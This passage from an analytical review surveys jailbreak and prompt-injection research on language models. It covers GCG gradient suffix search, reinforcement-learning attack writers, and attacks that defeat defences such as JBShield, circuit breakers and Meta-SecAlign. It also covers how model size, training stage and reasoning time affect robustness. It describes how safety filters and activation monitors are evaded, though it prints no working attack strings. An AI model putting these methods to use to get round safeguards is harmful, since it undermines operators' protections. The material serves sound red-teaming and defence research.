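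Defences that train the model to resist attacks also failed. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from the reported 2% to 96%. Against circuit breakers, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, which succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The same method succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence and 95% when the attacker did.

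Nasr and colleagues ran gradient search against only one defence, RPO, so their study gives little evidence of how it compares with other automated methods. GCG reached 96% and reinforcement learning 98%, which is almost the same. They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the human testers and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower rates than the search.

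### Breaking and repairing JBShield

JBShield is a more recent defence that monitors a model's activations. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% even for a version of GCG adapted to lower the first score and raise the second.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) retested JBShield on Llama-3-8B with 100 HarmBench requests. A version of GCG that only suppressed the refusal direction had a 6.1% success rate against the detector. Also lowering the harmful-content score raised the rate to 53.4%. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for all these suffixes, but JBShield did not act on it because the harmful-content score was low. The attack's success rate reached up to 30.7% against the full system, which also corrects the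 activations of suspicious prompts.

Derya and Sunar conclude that an attacker has to suppress refusal and evade the detector at the same time, but their results do not support the claim that suppressing refusal is necessary. They calculated success rates only over requests for which the search produced a suffix. The combined attack succeeded on 53.4% of 88 such requests, and an attack aimed only at the harmful-content score succeeded on 50% of 94. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests.

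Derya and Sunar's defence, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers form a pattern unlike that of ordinary harmless or harmful requests. Given one attack prompt and one ordinary prompt, RTV scores the attack as more unusual about 99% of the time. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

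This is a better test than most new defences get, but the team that designed RTV also designed the attack on it. Results can change a lot when a different team designs the attack, as they did for JBShield.

### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Jain and colleagues argue that a defence can be useful even if it fails against an all-knowing attacker. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, so they don't need an adversarial suffix. The attackers who matter most for a commercial service cannot see its weights or filters. Systems such as Apple's Face ID already depend partly on keeping their parameters secret. A defence may also be worth having if it multiplies the already large amount of computation needed to attack text models. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but they don't count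 a defence as secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it.

Robey and colleagues contrast GCG's 256,000 evaluations per suffix with the 20 or fewer queries that SmoothLLM typically needs per message, but the total computation also depends on how often each is run. An attacker runs GCG once to find a suffix that may work on many requests, while the operator runs SmoothLLM on every message. If a service makes ten copies of each message, its extra queries will match the attacker's 256,000 evaluations after about 28,000 messages.

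The claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort needs its own evidence. A good test would plot attack success against the number of queries or the amount of computation, with and without the defence, for attackers who know about it and those who do not. Some of the data from Nasr and colleagues come close to this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they somewhat understate how many queries the defences add, but even 46 queries is a small obstacle.

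The human competition gave mixed results. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another scenario, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard on. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rise probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. A fair comparison would assign testers at random to the defended or undefended system and give them equal time.

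An operator would also need to know whether published attacks still work on the defended system, since copying one takes almost no effort. The most direct evidence would be the share of attacks in real traffic that the defence stops and the share of harmless messages in that traffic that it rejects at the same threshold.

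## Whether larger and newer models resist gradient attacks

Several papers report that GCG and related searches succeed less often on larger and newer models. Having more weights may make a model harder to attack, but newer models have often had more safety training too, and researchers tend to run shorter searches on large models because each evaluation takes more compute. If the searches were too short, the apparent resistance would disappear with longer ones.

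One forward pass takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of tokens. Zou and colleagues' comparison of methods used 256,000 evaluations. The computation needed for that many evaluations of a model with 0.5 billion weights is enough for only 12,800 evaluations of a model with 10 billion. With 512 candidates per iteration, the attack can run for 25 iterations instead of 500.

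### Three models from three developers

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. They used AdvBench and 100 GPT-4o-written requests for harmful scripts. The table gives the attack success rates as measured by a search for refusal phrases and by GPT-4o as judge.

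| Model | AdvBench, phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrases | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0% | not reported | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the search for refusal phrases gave attack success rates about 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's judgments did for the two small models. The search was useless for GPT-OSS-20B because that model's written reasoning rarely contains the usual refusal phrases.

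Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, probably because their loss varies with the suffix in a more complicated way, though they did not measure that variation. The three models also differ in training data, safety training, tokenizer and reply format, and each size comes from a different developer, so the results can't separate the effect of size from these other differences. Llama-3.2-1B has only about twice as many weights as Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet its attack success rate on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o, was 23 points lower. Part of that gap may come from how readily the Qwen model answers harmful requests without any attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that the Qwen model refused only 56% of a different set of harmful requests when they added no suffix.

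The search was also short. Each model got 200 iterations with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used. The target began with "Sure", which may suit GPT-OSS-20B badly if its replies normally begin with reasoning. *Claudini* reports much better results from a different search on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety. Its target text skipped the reasoning and went straight to a verdict of "safe". The best published method succeeded on 48% of 40 new harmful requests and the best agent-written one on 80%. Fooling a filter is a different task from getting a harmful answer, so these rates do not replace the 4%, but they show that gradient search can work on a model of this size. The agent-written attack on the 70-billion-weight Meta-SecAlign shows that it can also work on a larger one.

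Tan and colleagues also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the phrase-based success rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate judged by GPT-4o fell slightly, from 39.9% to 37.8%.

They interpret the higher rates on coding requests as a sign that attackers can exploit a model's reasoning, because a model that checks its own answer may overlook harm in code. But the difference was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, which does not reason before answering, and small for Qwen. The coding requests may simply be easier to mistake for legitimate work. One of them asks for a script that deletes a server's audit logs, which an administrator might want for an ordinary reason.

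### One family at several sizes

Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences. Cakar and colleagues ran their continuous search, Soft-GCG, on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The attack success rate was 100% on the model with 270 million weights, 58% on the one with 1 billion, 34% on the one with 4 billion and 0% on the one with 12 billion. They did not test the 27-billion version.

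The first of these figures is weak evidence, because the smallest model became incoherent under attack and incoherent text contains no refusal phrases. The fall from 58% to 0% is stronger evidence, but Cakar and colleagues limit the finding to the computation they had available. They ran 500 steps on every model, although they had found 2,000 steps more reliable on Llama-2. They also note that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder. All four sizes share that vocabulary, so it could lower all the rates but does not by itself explain why they fall with size.

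In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests, with GCG and with ready-made templates such as a role-play framing. The last two columns give the average number of operations per request, in trillions, at which the attack had succeeded on half the requests.

| Model | GCG success | Template success | GCG cost | Template cost |
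|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold while the model grew about 15-fold. Each evaluation takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so most of the rise comes from running the same search on a larger model. The larger models also needed somewhat more steps. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers built from Qwen2.5, where different sizes needed about the same number of GCG iterations. In Pythia, an older model family, larger models needed more iterations.

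Size hardly protected against the templates, which work without gradients and cost far less.

Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every GCG search after ten steps of 128 candidates each, so a search could replace at most half of its 20 placeholder tokens. A success rate of 73% to 99% after so few steps suggests that the models would have answered many of these requests anyway, or that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, counted harmless replies as successes. The experiment is better evidence of how much compute early successes take than of how well a large model would resist a full search.

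### The same size with different training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also held size constant and varied the training. They tested four checkpoints of Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. Each checkpoint has 8 billion weights. The table gives attack success rates for GCG, PAIR (in which a second model rewrites the request) and the templates.

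| Training completed | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference alignment | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Instruction tuning gave the most protection, and later training stages removed part of it. Training can therefore change the attack success rate by tens of points without making the model larger, and more training does not always make a model safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that protection fell because the later stages included few attacks and rewarded correct answers rather than refusals, but they did not test this.

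Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original model to 75% on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version its developers trained further with reinforcement learning for safety, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that this training used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings do not resemble. That could explain why the training did not protect against GCG, but not why GCG worked better afterwards.

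### When attackers and defenders both get more compute

Howe and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on size. They fine-tuned ten Pythia models, which have the same design and training text but range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, for simple classification tasks. They then ran GCG on each model to find a ten-token suffix for each input that would change the model's answer.

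Larger size alone did not reliably make models more resistant to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam detection, the success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion weights than for one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference.

The trend was clearer in chat models: among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, larger ones were steadily more robust to GCG on harmful requests. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the small models' tendency to refuse less often did not inflate the attack's success rates. They suspect that chat models differ from the classifiers because developers had given them safety training and larger models learn more from each training example.

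Their adversarial training experiments support that explanation. In each round, they ran the attack on the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and normal texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

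To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Over the range they tested, the relation is roughly a power law:

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

Here $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the computation the attacker needs, and $c$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. On spam detection, $s$ was below 1 for every Pythia model. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would only double the computation the attacker needs.

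The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation on the same model. But attacking larger models took more computation for a given amount of defensive training, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could have the advantage at a large enough size. This extrapolates from binary classifiers to much larger systems. It also compares only amounts of computation, and doesn't account for the fact that a defender trains the model once while an attacker in this experiment has to run a new attack for every input.

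Robustness also depended on whether the new attack resembled the attacks used in training. Models trained against GCG suffixes resisted BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. Larger models kept most of their robustness, and smaller models kept less, when the adversarial tokens were placed 90% of the way through the text. No model reliably resisted adversarial tokens placed at the start. A defender who trains only against suffixes could therefore overestimate the robustness of models of every size.

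### More time to reason

Developers can also make a model use more computation when it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. In their main tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker could write almost anything in the passage and tried to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42.

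One attack used a passage containing many examples with the wrong answer. Longer passages made the attack stronger, but at any given length, its success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks by a language model that kept rewriting the passage also became less successful.

For a gradient-based test, the researchers replaced the passage with soft tokens, which are freely adjustable embeddings that need not match any real token. They sampled the model's reasoning on training problems, then adjusted the embeddings to increase the probability of that reasoning followed by the attacker's wrong answer. They tested the embeddings on new problems. More reasoning reduced the attack's success in nearly all the tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked at the highest reasoning levels tested. With several soft tokens and no limit on their size, the success rate soon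 approached 100%.

Soft tokens are a demanding test because every string of real tokens is also a possible choice of embeddings, so an ideal search over embeddings would do at least as well as an ideal search over text of the same length. But a successful attack with embeddings does not prove that a working text exists.

Reasoning helped less when the rules were unclear. An attacking model could usually find an innocent-sounding version of a harmful request that the target model would answer within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers did not break OpenAI's rules, so the judge was partly at fault. In a separate test, 40 people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules without knowing how long it would reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the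 three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning also did not protect every individual answer. At a given setting, attacks were often more successful when a model reasoned for unusually long than when it reasoned for the median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was sometimes stuck in an unproductive loop. Another attack caused o1-mini to reason less and made it more vulnerable.

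In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why extra reasoning had helped so little against altered images. It had lowered the attack success rate on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39% when the images were optimised against another model. They propose that a model must already be somewhat robust for reasoning to help, because it can use reasoning to follow a safety instruction only if it can still interpret the attacked input.

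The researchers tested part of this idea on three open models that accept images. Each image contained written text, and a gradient attack changed the pixels to make the model repeat that text. They measured the loss on the text after 300 steps, with and without an instruction to ignore writing in the image. In the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attack became harder. In a model with some adversarial training, the loss hardly changed (7.0 and 7.2). In the model with none, the loss was 2.0 without the instruction, and the attack succeeded outright with the instruction.

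These figures come from two runs per condition and measure the effect of an instruction, not of longer reasoning. In another experiment, longer reasoning gave an image model based on GPT-OSS-20B little robustness until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. This may not hold for GCG suffixes, since pixels are much easier to optimise than tokens.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

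Outsiders can't run GCG on a commercial model, so they depend on attacks transferring from open models. A failed transfer may mean that the closed model is robust, that the string was too specific to the open model, or that a separate filter blocked it. Ehghaghi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model and found that suffixes from Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on only 15% of requests. That low rate is weak evidence of what a search on Qwen3-8B itself could achieve.

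Developers can run gradient-based tests on their own closed models, as OpenAI's researchers did in the soft-token experiment. An independent institute could run them too if a developer gave it access to gradients. The models in that experiment are now several generations old. For a newer model, the most useful result would be a curve of attack success against computation, from a search long enough for the curve to level off.

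A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, may omit a gradient-based test because nobody ran one or because the developer kept the results private. Readers can't tell from the omission whether the model resists gradient attacks. They can't infer it from tests with readable prompts either. Of the two versions of Qwen3-4B, the one that did better against PAIR, which uses readable prompts, did much worse against GCG, which uses gradients.
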